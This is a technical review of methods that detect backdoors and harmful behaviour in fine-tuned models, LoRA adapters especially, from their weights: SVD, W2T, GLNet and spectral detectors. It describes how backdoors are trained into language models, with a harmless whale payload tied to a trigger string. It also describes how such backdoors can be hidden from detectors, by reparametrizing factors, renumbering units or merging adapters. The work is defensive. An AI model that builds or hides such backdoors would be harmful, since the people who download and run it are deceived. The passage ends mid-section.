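# Detecting backdoors and harmful behaviour in fine-tuned models from their weights

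## Fine-tuned models, backdoors and what weights can reveal

A neural network is a long chain of matrix multiplications with simple nonlinear steps in between, and the entries of those matrices are its weights. Most people who train a large language model or an image generator start from a base model, which is a pretrained model released by a company or research group. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as medical questions or drawings in one illustrator's style. Many upload the resulting weights to a public repository such as Hugging Face, where strangers download and run them.

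Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model gets its weights and sometimes a description from the uploader, which may be wrong. The model may also pass every test the downloader thinks of and still have a harmful behaviour that someone deliberately trained into it. Weight-based detection means looking for such behaviour in the weights, without running the model. This is the subject here, and methods that run the model are included only for comparison.

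### Fine-tuning and LoRA adapters

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, so the fine-tuned model is as large as the base model. If $W_0$ is one matrix of the base model and $W$ is the same matrix after fine-tuning, then $\Delta W = W - W_0$ is the weight update for that matrix. Anyone with both models can compute it.

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed training and storing only the change, in compressed form. (The name is short for low-rank adaptation.) They freeze $W_0$ and write the update as a product of two thin matrices:

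$$\Delta W = BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r}, \quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times k}.$$

The rank $r$ is a small number, chosen before fine-tuning, that limits how many independent directions the update can use. For an input $x$, the layer now outputs $W_0x + \frac{\alpha}{r}BAx$, where $\alpha$ is a constant. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. $A$ starts out random and $B$ starts as all zeros, so their product is zero and the model initially behaves exactly like the base model. The trained pairs of thin matrices, one pair for each adapted weight matrix, make up a LoRA adapter. A user can add the scaled product to $W_0$ once so that the model runs at its original speed, or subtract it again to load a different adapter.

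A matrix with 4096 rows and 4096 columns has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 16, $B$ and $A$ have 65,536 entries each, or 131,072 together, which is 1/128 of the full matrix. In general, $B$ and $A$ together have $r(n_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}})$ entries, while the full matrix has $n_{\text{in}}n_{\text{out}}$. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives this comparison for a rank of 8.

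A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, has several such matrices in every layer. Four of them, the query, key, value and output projections, belong to attention, the step in which each position in a text draws information from other positions. Hu and colleagues count two more in the feed-forward block that follows. They adapted only attention matrices, and in most experiments only the query and value projections. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, using rank 4 on those two projections in all 96 layers meant training about 18 million numbers and reduced the file from 350 GB to 35 MB.

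Even a rank-1 change can be enough. On WikiSQL, where the task is to turn questions into database queries, GPT-3 with these two projections adapted reached 73.4% accuracy at rank 1 and 73.5% at rank 64, a difference well within the noise. When Hu and colleagues compared a rank-8 and a rank-64 adapter from the same base model, the strongest directions overlapped and the others mostly did not. They suspect that the others hold largely random noise from training. They do not expect a small rank to be enough for every task, and give a new language as a likely exception. Where a small rank is enough, the adapter is easier to read, because what the model learned sits in a few directions of each matrix.

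### Backdoors, triggers and payloads

A backdoor is behaviour trained into a model that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input. The payload is the output that the model then produces. Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024), in *PEFTGuard*, write the definition as a function with two branches. With $t$ for the trigger,

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} f_{\text{clean}}(x) & \text{if } t \notin x, \\ f_{\text{harmful}}(x) & \text{if } t \in x. \end{cases}$$

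The upper branch matters as much as the lower one. An attacker wants people to download the model, so the model has to do its advertised job well.

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) trained a harmless backdoor into Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters. When the prompt contains the string «DEPLOY-7», the model still gives a helpful answer but, from the second sentence on, includes a remark about whales. The string is the trigger and the whale remark is the payload. To create the training data, they had a second model answer ordinary instructions twice, once plainly and once under a hidden instruction to steer towards whales. They then added the trigger to a random 20% of the training prompts and paired those prompts with the whale answers, while the rest kept the plain ones. A trigger can also be a topic. In another of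 their models, any prompt about classical music triggers the whale remarks.

This would be an attack if insecure code or a political slogan took the place of the whales. Adapters make the attack cheap. Sun and colleagues note that it takes only consumer-grade graphics cards, and that an attacker can merge a backdoored adapter with benign ones and distribute the result.

### Why testing the outputs may not be enough

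Running a model is the obvious way to check its behaviour, but this can miss a backdoor because the tester does not know the trigger. A tester guessing three-token strings (tokens are the word fragments a language model works with) from a vocabulary of 100,000 has $10^{15}$ candidates to try, and the trigger may be a topic rather than a string. Methods that inspect activations, the intermediate values a network computes while producing an output, have the same problem because activations exist only for inputs that someone has fed in. *Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) cites a harder case from earlier work by Draguns and colleagues, who used cryptography to build backdoors that no polynomial-time method can elicit.

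In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) argue that running each adapter on probe inputs is too slow for a repository with thousands of adapters. The answers also depend on how the tester words the prompts.

There are some outputs that nobody is allowed to produce, even to test a model. The clearest case is an image adapter trained to generate child sexual abuse material (CSAM), because a moderator who tests it by generating images may be committing an offence. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, starts from this problem. Moderators can't rely on the adapter's description instead, because the uploader writes it.

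Weights are not always better evidence than outputs or activations. Petrowitsch and colleagues retrained each of their backdoors with a penalty for departing from the base model on inputs without the trigger. The methods that compare outputs or activations on ordinary text then ranked the payload's words far down, while their best weight-based method was mostly unaffected. But they could also hide a backdoor from the weight-based methods by renumbering the hidden units inside the layers, which leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. This did not hide it from the output and activation comparisons. No single method resisted both changes. The paper also cites theoretical results that backdoors can in principle be undetectable, so a detector can only be better or worse on a given class of attack.

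Running the model also makes it possible to screen individual prompts. *LoRAScan* (2026) describes a defence that monitors an adapter's activations during use and rejects prompts that make a small set of them spike. This lets a user keep a suspect adapter and block the inputs that trigger it, whereas a weight-based detector has to classify the adapter file before any prompt is entered.

### What a weight reader can be asked

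People who say they can read a model's weights may mean quite different things, and how much a good result matters depends on which they mean.

The narrowest task is to decide whether a backdoor is present. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues have a detector for this, which returns a yes or a no. If it correctly returned a yes for the whale model, the owner would still not learn that the backdoor involves whales or «DEPLOY-7».

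Another approach is to recover the subject or skill that the fine-tuning taught. Africa and colleagues classify image adapters by what the training pictures showed. They use the apparent age of people in harmless portraits as a lawful stand-in for the content they cannot study. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) predicts attributes of an adapter's training data and the adapter's score on a set of science questions. Here the answer comes from a list the researchers fixed beforehand. An adapter with an innocent subject can also have a backdoor.

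The most ambitious task is to describe in words, without such a list, the behaviour the model acquired. Kabra and colleagues call predicting a single number from weights substantially weaker than producing a structured description of what a network has learned. False positives are a risk here too. Petrowitsch and colleagues looked for triggers by ranking words by how strongly the fine-tuned matrices had learned to respond to them, and the true trigger often ranked near the top. It ranked just as high in control models fine-tuned on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. The ranking had detected strings the model learned to recognise during fine-tuning, and a model can learn to recognise a string without behaving abnormally when it appears.

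### Where the idea came from

Researchers were predicting properties of networks from their weights before LoRA existed. Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, trained about 120,000 small image classifiers on four datasets and then tried to predict each one's accuracy without running it on any images. For each layer they took seven summary numbers (the mean, the variance and five percentiles) of the weights and of the biases, 56 in all. A standard regression method using these summaries reached an $R^2$ above 0.98, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The summaries also gave better predictions than the full list of weights. The result is weak evidence about present-day models, because each network had only 4,970 weights and accuracy is a much blunter property than a hidden behaviour. But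 it established that trained weights can serve as data for another learning algorithm. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning*, place it among the early works of a field that now also includes learning compact representations of whole models and generating new weights.

### Singular value decomposition

Most weight-based methods for adapters begin by taking the update apart in the same way. Singular value decomposition rewrites a matrix as a sum of simple pieces, ordered from strongest to weakest:

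$$\Delta W = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_r \ge 0.$$

Each $v_i$ is a direction in the layer's input and each $u_i$ a direction in its output. All have length 1, the $v_i$ are at right angles to one another, and so are the $u_i$. The singular values $\sigma_i$ are the strengths. A LoRA update of rank $r$ has at most $r$ of them above zero. The effect on an input $x$ shows what the pieces do:

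$$\Delta W x = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\, (v_i^{\top} x)\, u_i.$$

The product $v_i^{\top}x$ measures how well the input matches the pattern $v_i$. The layer multiplies this match by the gain $\sigma_i$ and adds $u_i$, scaled by the result, to its output. So if fine-tuning has trained a layer to push its output towards whales whenever the internal mark of «DEPLOY-7» is present in its input, we would hope to find a large $\sigma_i$ whose $v_i$ matches the mark and whose $u_i$ points towards whales. Africa and colleagues consider the ideal case of a single cue $a$ and a single learned direction $w$, with $\Delta W = \gamma w a^{\top}$. Then $u_1$ is $w$ scaled to length 1 (up to its sign, which the decomposition leaves open), whatever the size of $\gamma$. Real updates are messier because every token of the training data contributes to them, not only the trigger.

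Hu and colleagues' measurements on GPT-3 suggest why one should decompose the update rather than the fine-tuned matrix. They measured size by the square root of the sum of squared entries. One original query matrix had size 61.95 and its rank-4 update had size 6.91, but the part of the original matrix along the update's directions had size 0.32. The update was small compared with the whole matrix, but about twenty times larger than the original matrix in the few directions it used.

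The decomposition also depends only on the product $BA$. $B$ and $A$ are awkward to compare separately, because infinitely many pairs give the same product. Some detectors keep the directions, while others keep only spectral statistics, which are numbers computed from the singular values. One such statistic is the largest singular value divided by the sum of all of them, which is 0.8 for singular values of 8, 1 and 1, and 0.4 for 4, 3 and 3.

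### How researchers score a detector

A weight-based detector usually gives each model a score, which should be higher for backdoored models than for clean ones. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random backdoored model scores higher than a random clean one. For example, if two backdoored models score 0.9 and 0.4 and two clean ones score 0.6 and 0.1, three of the four backdoored-clean pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

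To turn a ranking into decisions, a detector needs a cut-off score above which it flags a model as backdoored. The false positive rate is the share of clean models it flags. In the small example, a cut-off of 0.7 gives no false positives but misses one backdoor, while 0.3 catches both backdoors but flags one clean model in two. Even a detector with a high AUROC can have a high false positive rate at a cut-off that catches most backdoors. Kabra and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.93 for their detector on one kind of backdoor, in toy networks of about 2,000 parameters. At the cut-off where it caught 94% of the backdoored networks, it also flagged 20% of the clean ones.

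These figures are meaningful only for models that were not used to train the detector. Researchers therefore fit the detector on one part of their collection, the training split, and score it on the rest, the test split. Near-duplicate models in the two splits can inflate the score. To avoid this, Unterthiner and colleagues trained only one network per combination of settings. They pointed to an earlier collection with three networks per combination, which differed only in their random starting point. The property under study varied about a hundred times less among networks with the same settings than across the collection, so a predictor trained on one of them could easily have predicted the property for the others in the test split.

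A detector that cleanly separates backdoored models from benign ones may still fail on an unfamiliar attack. Kabra and colleagues tested a hand-designed statistic, computed from a model's attention matrices, on several kinds of backdoor. It had an AUROC of 0.927 on the kind that leaves a strong mark in those matrices. The AUROC fell to 0.445, slightly worse than chance, when the attacker accepted a less reliable backdoor to make the mark fainter.

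## W2T: one representation for each adapter update

Infinitely many pairs of factors $B$ and $A$ give the same update, so a program that learns from the numbers in an adapter file may learn about the particular pair instead of the update. Han and colleagues' method, W2T (Weight-to-Token), converts all pairs that give the same update into one standard representation before any learning starts.

### Why raw factors mislead

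Take any invertible $r \times r$ matrix $G$. Replace $B$ by $BG$ and $A$ by $G^{-1}A$, and the two changes cancel:

$$(BG)(G^{-1}A) = B\,(GG^{-1})\,A = BA = \Delta W.$$

The adapted layer gives the same output for every input, so nobody could tell the two adapters apart by running them. Here is a case small enough to check by hand:

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

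The new factors and their product are

$$BG = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad G^{-1}A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad (BG)(G^{-1}A) = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both factors have changed, while $\Delta W$ and its singular values, 2 and 1, have not. (The singular values of the left factor alone did change, from 2 and 1 to about 2.92 and 0.68. Anyone computing spectral statistics has to compute them from the product.)

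Comparing the stored numbers can even rank the opposite update as closer to the original than an identical one. Suppose we write each file's eight numbers as a list and compare lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. With $G = -I$, the factors become $-B$ and $-A$. Every stored number changes sign, so the similarity to the original file is −1, although the update is identical. If we change the sign of only $B$, the update becomes $-\Delta W$, the opposite of the original, but the similarity is $-3/7$, or about −0.43.

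Separate training runs also end up with different factors because $A$ starts out random. In *Learning on LoRAs*, Putterman, Lim and colleagues (2024) showed how much this can hurt predictions made from the factors. They trained 3,900 rank-4 adapters for the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4, each on 21 photographs of one celebrity, and tried to predict each adapter's CLIP score, an automatic measure of how well generated images match their prompts. An ordinary neural network that took the raw factors as input fitted its training adapters well, with a mean squared error of 0.047. On new adapters its error was 0.988, no better than guessing. The same kind of network had an error of 0.169 on new adapters when it took the multiplied-out matrices $\Delta W$ instead.

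An uploader could also exploit the ambiguity by multiplying the factors by a random $G$ and its inverse before uploading them. This takes almost no compute and doesn't change the model's outputs, but a detector trained on raw factors would get unfamiliar numbers.

This trick differs from the renumbering of hidden units that Petrowitsch and colleagues used to hide a backdoor. Renumbering also rearranges the base model's weights, which someone who distributes only a small adapter leaves unchanged. Putterman and colleagues similarly suggest that renumbering matters less when learning from adapters, because the network that took the multiplied-out matrices did well without accounting for it.

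### The canonical form

The singular value decomposition of $\Delta W$ is the same whatever $G$ is, so Han and colleagues represent the update by the triples $(u_k, v_k, \sigma_k)$, one for each of the $r$ pieces. They use this list as their canonical form, meaning that it is the same for every pair of factors that gives the same update. The direct way to get it is to multiply out $BA$ and decompose the result, which for a large model means decomposing a matrix with millions of entries for every adapted layer.

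A shortcut gives the same answer from the thin factors. QR decomposition writes a tall matrix as $QR$, where the columns of $Q$ have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and $R$ is a small upper triangular matrix. Apply it to $B$ and to the transpose of $A$:

$$B = Q_B R_B, \qquad A^{\top} = Q_A R_A.$$

Substituting these into the product gives

$$\Delta W = Q_B \underbrace{(R_B R_A^{\top})}_{M} Q_A^{\top}.$$

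The core matrix $M$ is only $r \times r$. Its singular value decomposition $M = \hat{U}\Sigma\hat{V}^{\top}$ is cheap, and

$$\Delta W = (Q_B\hat{U})\,\Sigma\,(Q_A\hat{V})^{\top}.$$

The columns of $Q_B\hat{U}$ still have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, because $(Q_B\hat{U})^{\top}(Q_B\hat{U}) = \hat{U}^{\top}Q_B^{\top}Q_B\hat{U} = I$. The same is true of $Q_A\hat{V}$, so this is an exact singular value decomposition of $\Delta W$.

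The altered pair from the example shows the cancellation at work. $BG$ is already upper triangular, so $Q_B = I$ and $R_B = BG$. Working through the other factor gives

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} \sqrt{2} & \sqrt{2} \\ -1/\sqrt{2} & 1/\sqrt{2} \end{pmatrix}.$$

The rows of $M$ are at right angles and have lengths 2 and 1, so these lengths are its singular values. Multiplying back by $Q_A$ gives $u_1 = v_1 = (1, 0)$ and $u_2 = v_2 = (0, 1)$. The original pair gives the same triples, although its core matrix is different.

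For a $d \times k$ matrix, this method takes on the order of $(d+k)r^2 + r^3$ operations, compared with $dkr$ for decomposing the full product. With $d = k = 4096$ and $r = 8$, that is about 525,000 operations instead of 134 million. Han and colleagues timed both methods and found medians of 0.78 and 73 milliseconds, a speed-up of about 93 times. The two sets of singular values differed by around $3 \times 10^{-6}$, which is rounding error.

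Two ambiguities remain. Changing the sign of both $u_k$ and $v_k$ leaves $\sigma_k u_k v_k^{\top}$ unchanged, so W2T applies a fixed sign rule. Equal singular values are harder to handle because they don't determine unique directions. For example, if $\Delta W$ is the $2 \times 2$ identity matrix, both singular values are 1 and any two perpendicular directions are valid. The construction returns the coordinate axes when it starts from $B = A = I$, but the rotated axes when it starts from $B = R$ and $A = R^{\top}$, where $R$ is a rotation by 45 degrees. No sign rule can make these results match. Han and colleagues acknowledge both ambiguities. Exact ties should be rare in trained weights, except in updates that don't use their full rank. These have singular values of zero, whose directions are arbitrary.

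### From triples to an embedding

The canonical form is still a long list of vectors. W2T uses two small transformers to turn it into an embedding, a single vector that summarises the whole adapter.

Each adapted matrix, such as the query projection in layer 3, is a position. A rank-8 adapter has eight triples at every position, and W2T makes one token from each triple. (A token here is a vector that a transformer handles as one item, not a word fragment.) The output direction $u_k$ and the input direction $v_k$ go through separate learned maps, $\phi_u$ and $\phi_v$. A further learned matrix combines the results:

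$$z_k = W_{\text{fuse}}\,[\phi_u(u_k) \,\Vert\, \phi_v(v_k)].$$

The singular value comes in afterwards. A small network takes $\log(1+\sigma_k)$ and outputs a scale $\gamma_k$ and a shift $\beta_k$, and the token is

$$\tau_k = z_k \odot (1 + \tanh \gamma_k) + \beta_k,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. As $\tanh$ stays between −1 and 1, the strength of a piece can shrink an entry to almost nothing or at most double it, before the shift.

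The rank-level transformer then processes the tokens of one position together, so the representation of one direction can depend on the others. A weighted average merges them into one vector per position. Each token's weight is its singular value divided by the sum of the singular values at that position, which would give 2/3 and 1/3 in the worked example. This weighting suits adapters whose weak directions are mostly training noise, as Hu and colleagues suspected of theirs, but it might suit backdoors less well. If a backdoor used a weak direction, that direction's token would get little weight in the average, although the rank-level transformer could have carried some of its information into the other tokens.

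W2T adds a learned vector for the layer's depth and another for the type of matrix, and the position-level transformer processes all positions together. An average with learned weights then gives the embedding. Han and colleagues train a classifier or regressor on this embedding to make predictions. Their version for face attributes has 17.75 million parameters, fewer than any of the networks they compare it with.

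### GLNet: handling the ambiguity inside the network

Putterman and colleagues had already dealt with the same ambiguity in another way. Their network, GLNet, takes the raw factors and keeps track of $G$ until it cancels. (GL stands for "general linear", the name of the group of invertible matrices.) A GLNet layer multiplies $B$ from the left by a learned matrix $\Phi$ and $A$ from the right by the transpose of a learned matrix $\Psi$. If the input is $(BG, G^{-1}A)$, the output is $(\Phi BG, G^{-1}A\Psi^{\top})$, so $G$ is still in the same place as before. Mathematicians call this property equivariance, and Putterman and colleagues prove that every linear layer with this property has this form. The last stage multiplies the two outputs:

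$$(\Phi BG)(G^{-1}A\Psi^{\top}) = \Phi\,\Delta W\,\Psi^{\top}.$$

The result no longer contains $G$. $\Phi$ and $\Psi$ have about 32 rows each, so the result is a matrix of about $32 \times 32$ for each adapted matrix, small enough for an ordinary network to take as input.

An ordinary nonlinear step between two such layers would break the property. GLNet instead rescales whole rows of $B$ by amounts that depend on the row sums of the product, and treats $A$ the same way using column sums. In practice, one linear layer was often enough, and the nonlinear step was left out. Without that step, GLNet is an ordinary network applied to small learned summaries of $\Delta W$.

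$\Phi\,\Delta W\,\Psi^{\top}$ depends only on $\Delta W$, so sign ambiguity and equal singular values cause no problems for GLNet. Han and colleagues consider it a drawback that every layer before the last stage must be equivariant under $G$, which rules out standard architectures. W2T removes the symmetry at the start and can use any network after that.

In Putterman and colleagues' own tests, GLNet had a CLIP-score error of 0.111, the lowest of five methods. It also predicted five attributes of the celebrity in the training photographs with 91.3% accuracy, against 77.3% for a network that took only the singular values. Singular values leave out a lot of information. For example, changing the sign of $B$ can ruin the fine-tuned model but doesn't affect them. But the singular values were better for predicting how many different images an adapter had trained on, with 73.1% accuracy against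 GLNet's 46.8%. GLNet's accuracy was only about what it would have achieved by guessing which kinds of object were in the training images and counting them. On language-model adapters, GLNet identified which of 19 sources of science questions had been in the training data 60.5% of the time, against 51.6% for the network using raw factors.

GLNet can take adapters of different ranks. Putterman and colleagues trained it on rank-4 adapters and tested it on ranks from 1 to 32. It mostly kept its accuracy on face attributes, with some loss at rank 1.

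### Predicting attributes of the training data

Han and colleagues tested W2T on large collections of adapters they had trained themselves. They used 80% of each collection for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing, and averaged the results over five runs. All the adapters have rank 8 and change only the query and value projections.

Three collections of adapters test whether W2T can recover attributes of the training data. The first contains 20,000 adapters for the language model Llama-3.2-3B, each trained on a single text from the GoEmotions dataset, labelled with one or more of 28 emotions. The second contains 10,177 adapters for the image model Stable Diffusion 1.4, each trained on 21 images of one celebrity from CelebA, a dataset of face photographs labelled with 40 attributes such as grey hair. The third contains 11,788 adapters for the same image model, each trained on one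 bird photograph from the CUB dataset, which has 312 attributes.

W2T reports F1, which combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of true labels that the classifier finds. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each label, so rare labels count as much as common ones.

| Collection | Macro-F1, W2T | Macro-F1, GLNet | Macro-F1, best raw-factor network | AUROC, W2T | AUROC, GLNet |
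|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoEmotions | 5.67% | 1.17% | 2.87% | 0.613 | 0.478 |
| CelebA | 50.38% | 48.61% | 15.61% | 0.896 | 0.895 |
| CUB | 18.34% | 10.73% | 7.44% | 0.737 | 0.698 |

W2T does better than the other methods on GoEmotions, but all of them do poorly. Its macro-F1 of 5.67% means that it fails on most emotions. Its AUROC of 0.613 suggests that the weights carry a little information about the emotion, but W2T isn't reliable enough to label adapters. Perhaps one short text doesn't change an adapter's weights much.

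On CelebA, W2T and GLNet are nearly tied. The results don't include the spread across the five runs, so the small difference between them may be chance. Both clearly outperform the three networks that take raw factors, which had AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.61 on CelebA.

Han and colleagues also list accuracies of 96% to 99% on some CelebA attributes, such as wearing a necklace or having pale skin. These figures sound better than they are because, if an attribute is rare, a classifier that always answers "no" is nearly always right. The macro-F1 of about 50% is a better guide to performance across all 40 attributes. The bird results also need some caution because Han and colleagues split the collection by adapter, so photographs of the same species can be in both the training and the test split.

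### Predicting accuracy

W2T's best results are in predicting an adapter's accuracy on its task. Han and colleagues trained 10,000 adapters on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, with randomly chosen training settings. They then used W2T to predict each adapter's accuracy on the test questions. Its predictions were off by 0.32 percentage points on average, compared with 0.43 for GLNet and 0.77 for the best raw-factor network. The correlation between predicted and true accuracy was 0.990 for W2T and 0.928 for GLNet. W2T's lead was much smaller when they compared only the order of the adapters, at 0.954 against GLNet's 0.942.

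It isn't clear how much W2T had to learn about science questions to do this. All 10,000 adapters were trained on the same full dataset and differed only in settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, so an encoder could do well by estimating how far training had moved the weights. A similar experiment by Putterman and colleagues supports this explanation. They predicted the accuracy of 2,000 adapters on a harder set of science questions. Singular values alone, which hold no information about which directions an update uses, reached an $R^2$ of 0.983, almost as good as GLNet's 0.987.

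### Finding adapters for the same task

For the retrieval test, Han and colleagues froze the encoder trained on ARC-Easy accuracy and used it to search a pool of 1,296 adapters. The pool is split roughly equally among four tasks: harder science questions (ARC-Challenge), yes/no reading questions (BoolQ), school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and short Python programs (MBPP). Given a query adapter trained on a few examples of one task, the search should rank adapters for that task first. NDCG@10 scores the first ten results, with more credit for correct ones near the top, and a perfect score is 100%.

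| Task | W2T | GLNet | Cosine similarity of raw factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 99.14% | 77.84% | 39.90% |
| BoolQ | 50.76% | 0.00% | 45.17% |
| GSM8K | 24.97% | 16.65% | 33.41% |
| MBPP | 87.96% | 81.39% | 24.42% |
| Average | 65.71% | 43.97% | 35.73% |

W2T has the best average, but on GSM8K it scores lower than raw cosine similarity, which requires no training, and one of the raw-factor networks, which scores 29.55%. About a quarter of the pool is GSM8K adapters, so a random ordering would score about 25% on average, and W2T does no better than that. Han and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between the task the encoder trained on and the task it had to search for. W2T's near-perfect score on ARC-Challenge fits that explanation, since ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge are two parts of one benchmark.

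The query adapters were trained on between 1 and 256 examples. W2T scored 42.77% with one example, 60.94% with eight and 72.03% with 256, so most of the gain came within the first eight examples.

### Which part does the work, and does it transfer?

To test which parts of W2T matter, Han and colleagues removed them one at a time and repeated the CelebA test. Removing either the rank-level or the position-level transformer made the results slightly worse. When the network took the flattened factors instead of the canonical form, the results fell nearly to the level of the raw-factor networks. In a separate check, they applied 30 random choices of $G$ at each of several strengths. The embeddings hardly changed and the predictions stayed the same. Without the canonical form, both changed a great deal. This is good evidence that the canonical form, rather than the choice of transformers, accounts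 for most of the advantage over raw factors. These results don't explain the differences between W2T and GLNet, which both deal with the ambiguity.

W2T trained on CelebA adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.4 reached a macro-F1 of 48.06% on adapters for version 1.5 without retraining, compared with 50.24% for a W2T trained on version 1.5 directly. GLNet reached 46.41% and the best raw-factor network 11.51%. The two versions are closely related and share an architecture, so this was an easy kind of transfer. *GL Equivariant Metanetworks for Learning on Low Rank Weight Spaces* (Putterman, Lim and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the GLNet work, also reports transfer between models of one family. Neither result shows whether transfer works across unrelated base models, and a repository has adapters for many of those.

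### Learning from adapters without labels

W2T and GLNet both need a label for every training adapter. In *Adapters as Data*, Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer without labels. Their model is an autoencoder, in which an encoder converts an adapter into a list of numbers called the latent and a decoder rebuilds the adapter's weights from the latent. The rebuilding error is the only training signal.

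The adapters come from a collection called weights2weights, or w2w, which Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2024) built for *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models*. They took about 65,000 labelled photographs from CelebA, generated ten images of the same face from each, and trained a rank-1 adapter on each set. They flattened the raw factors and reduced each adapter to 1,000 coordinates with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. A linear classifier on these coordinates gives a direction for each attribute. Moving an adapter's weights along the "beard" direction produces a model that draws the same person with a beard.

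So raw factors worked well here without a canonical form. The rank is probably part of the reason. At rank 1, $G$ is a single nonzero number $c$, so two pairs with the same product can differ only by multiplying one factor by $c$ and dividing the other by $c$.

Grävinghoff and colleagues trained on about 5,700 of these adapters. Their latent compresses each adapter only slightly, to 79,872 numbers, about four fifths of its original size. It was also not much better than the raw weights for finding attributes, since directions fitted to either gave comparable edits. Its advantage was robustness to noise. When they added random noise at three quarters of the natural spread of the raw weights or of the latents, most of the altered raw adapters produced textures instead of faces, while the altered latents still gave recognisable people.

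Grävinghoff and colleagues also trained one autoencoder on rank-1 and rank-2 adapters together. On a scale of visual difference where 0 means identical images, its rank-1 reconstructions scored 0.29, compared with 0.22 for the autoencoder trained only on rank 1. Its rank-2 reconstructions scored 0.35. They attribute the worse reconstructions to using one model for both ranks. Another possible cause is that rank 2 brings back the full ambiguity of the factors, which their method does not remove.

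The adapters in the w2w collection cover only 9,256 different people, and some people have more than one adapter. Grävinghoff and colleagues split the collection by adapter, so the same person can appear in both the training and test splits, and they say this makes their scores for attribute directions optimistic. The W2T collection of CelebA adapters avoids this problem because it has one adapter per person.

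Learning without labels would be useful for harmful adapters, since labelled examples are scarce. But this autoencoder has been trained only on adapters for human faces. Grävinghoff and colleagues leave open whether it could represent even the dog-breed adapters that come with w2w.

### Backdoors and harmful behaviour

Han and colleagues did not test W2T on backdoors or harmful behaviour. The labels in their experiments are all attributes of ordinary training data, accuracy scores or task names.

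An encoder trained on such labels could easily miss a backdoor. Suppose someone builds a trigger into an ARC-Easy adapter that otherwise answers science questions as well as a clean one. Both adapters would have the same task and accuracy labels, so training would not reward the encoder for telling them apart.

The canonical form itself loses no information about the update, because anyone can rebuild $\Delta W$ from the triples. It therefore keeps any mark a backdoor leaves in the update, and a W2T encoder trained on labelled backdoored and clean adapters might find it. That experiment would also have to cover merged adapters, because one of the attacks Sun and colleagues describe merges a backdoored adapter with harmless ones. Han and colleagues restrict W2T to single adapters on a fixed base model.

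Han and colleagues expect that methods like theirs could be used to profile and filter other people's adapters on a large scale. They warn against treating the results as definitive judgments of a model's capability, intent or safety, and recommend them only as aids to analysis. Rejecting uploads to a repository because of a W2T score alone would go against that advice.

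## Spectral detectors for backdoored adapters

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained a detector on labelled backdoored and clean adapters, the kind of experiment that W2T lacks. They reduce each weight update to five numbers, a much simpler input than W2T's, and fit a small classifier to these numbers. They chose the five numbers because they expect a backdoor to change the singular values in a particular way.

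### The concentration hypothesis

An ordinary fine-tuning dataset teaches a model many things at once, so the weight update should spread over many singular directions. A backdoor is one simple rule, to produce the payload when the trigger appears. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expect this rule to dominate the update, giving a backdoored adapter one large singular value and many small ones.

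If the adapter learned only the rule, its update would have only one nonzero singular value. But a backdoored adapter also learns its advertised task, usually from 95% or more of its training data. Suppose the task alone gives singular values of 4, 3, 2 and 1, so that the largest is 40% of the sum. If the backdoor adds a component with singular value 2, orthogonal to the others, the largest value falls to 33% of the sum and the update looks less concentrated. If the added singular value is 20 instead, it makes up 67% of the sum. So the hypothesis requires the backdoor to be stronger than most of what the adapter learned from its other data. It also requires clean adapters to be less concentrated, which may not hold if the clean task is itself a simple rule.

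Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues cite two earlier works in support, but neither tested this. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, studied the reverse situation, where the base model has the backdoor and someone fine-tunes it on clean data. LoRA is bad at removing such a backdoor. One of their tests used BERT, an older language model, with the letters "mn" as the trigger. The attack success rate (the share of triggered inputs that produce the payload) was 99.7% after clean LoRA training and 77.6% after full fine-tuning.

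Luong and Chen explain this by the weakness of LoRA updates. For a simplified model with one linear layer, they derive how much someone would have to scale up the clean update before it overrides the backdoor:

$$s^{\star} = \frac{\rho_{\text{bd}}}{\rho_{\text{eff}}} \cdot \frac{\sigma_{\text{pre}}}{\sigma_{\Delta}}.$$

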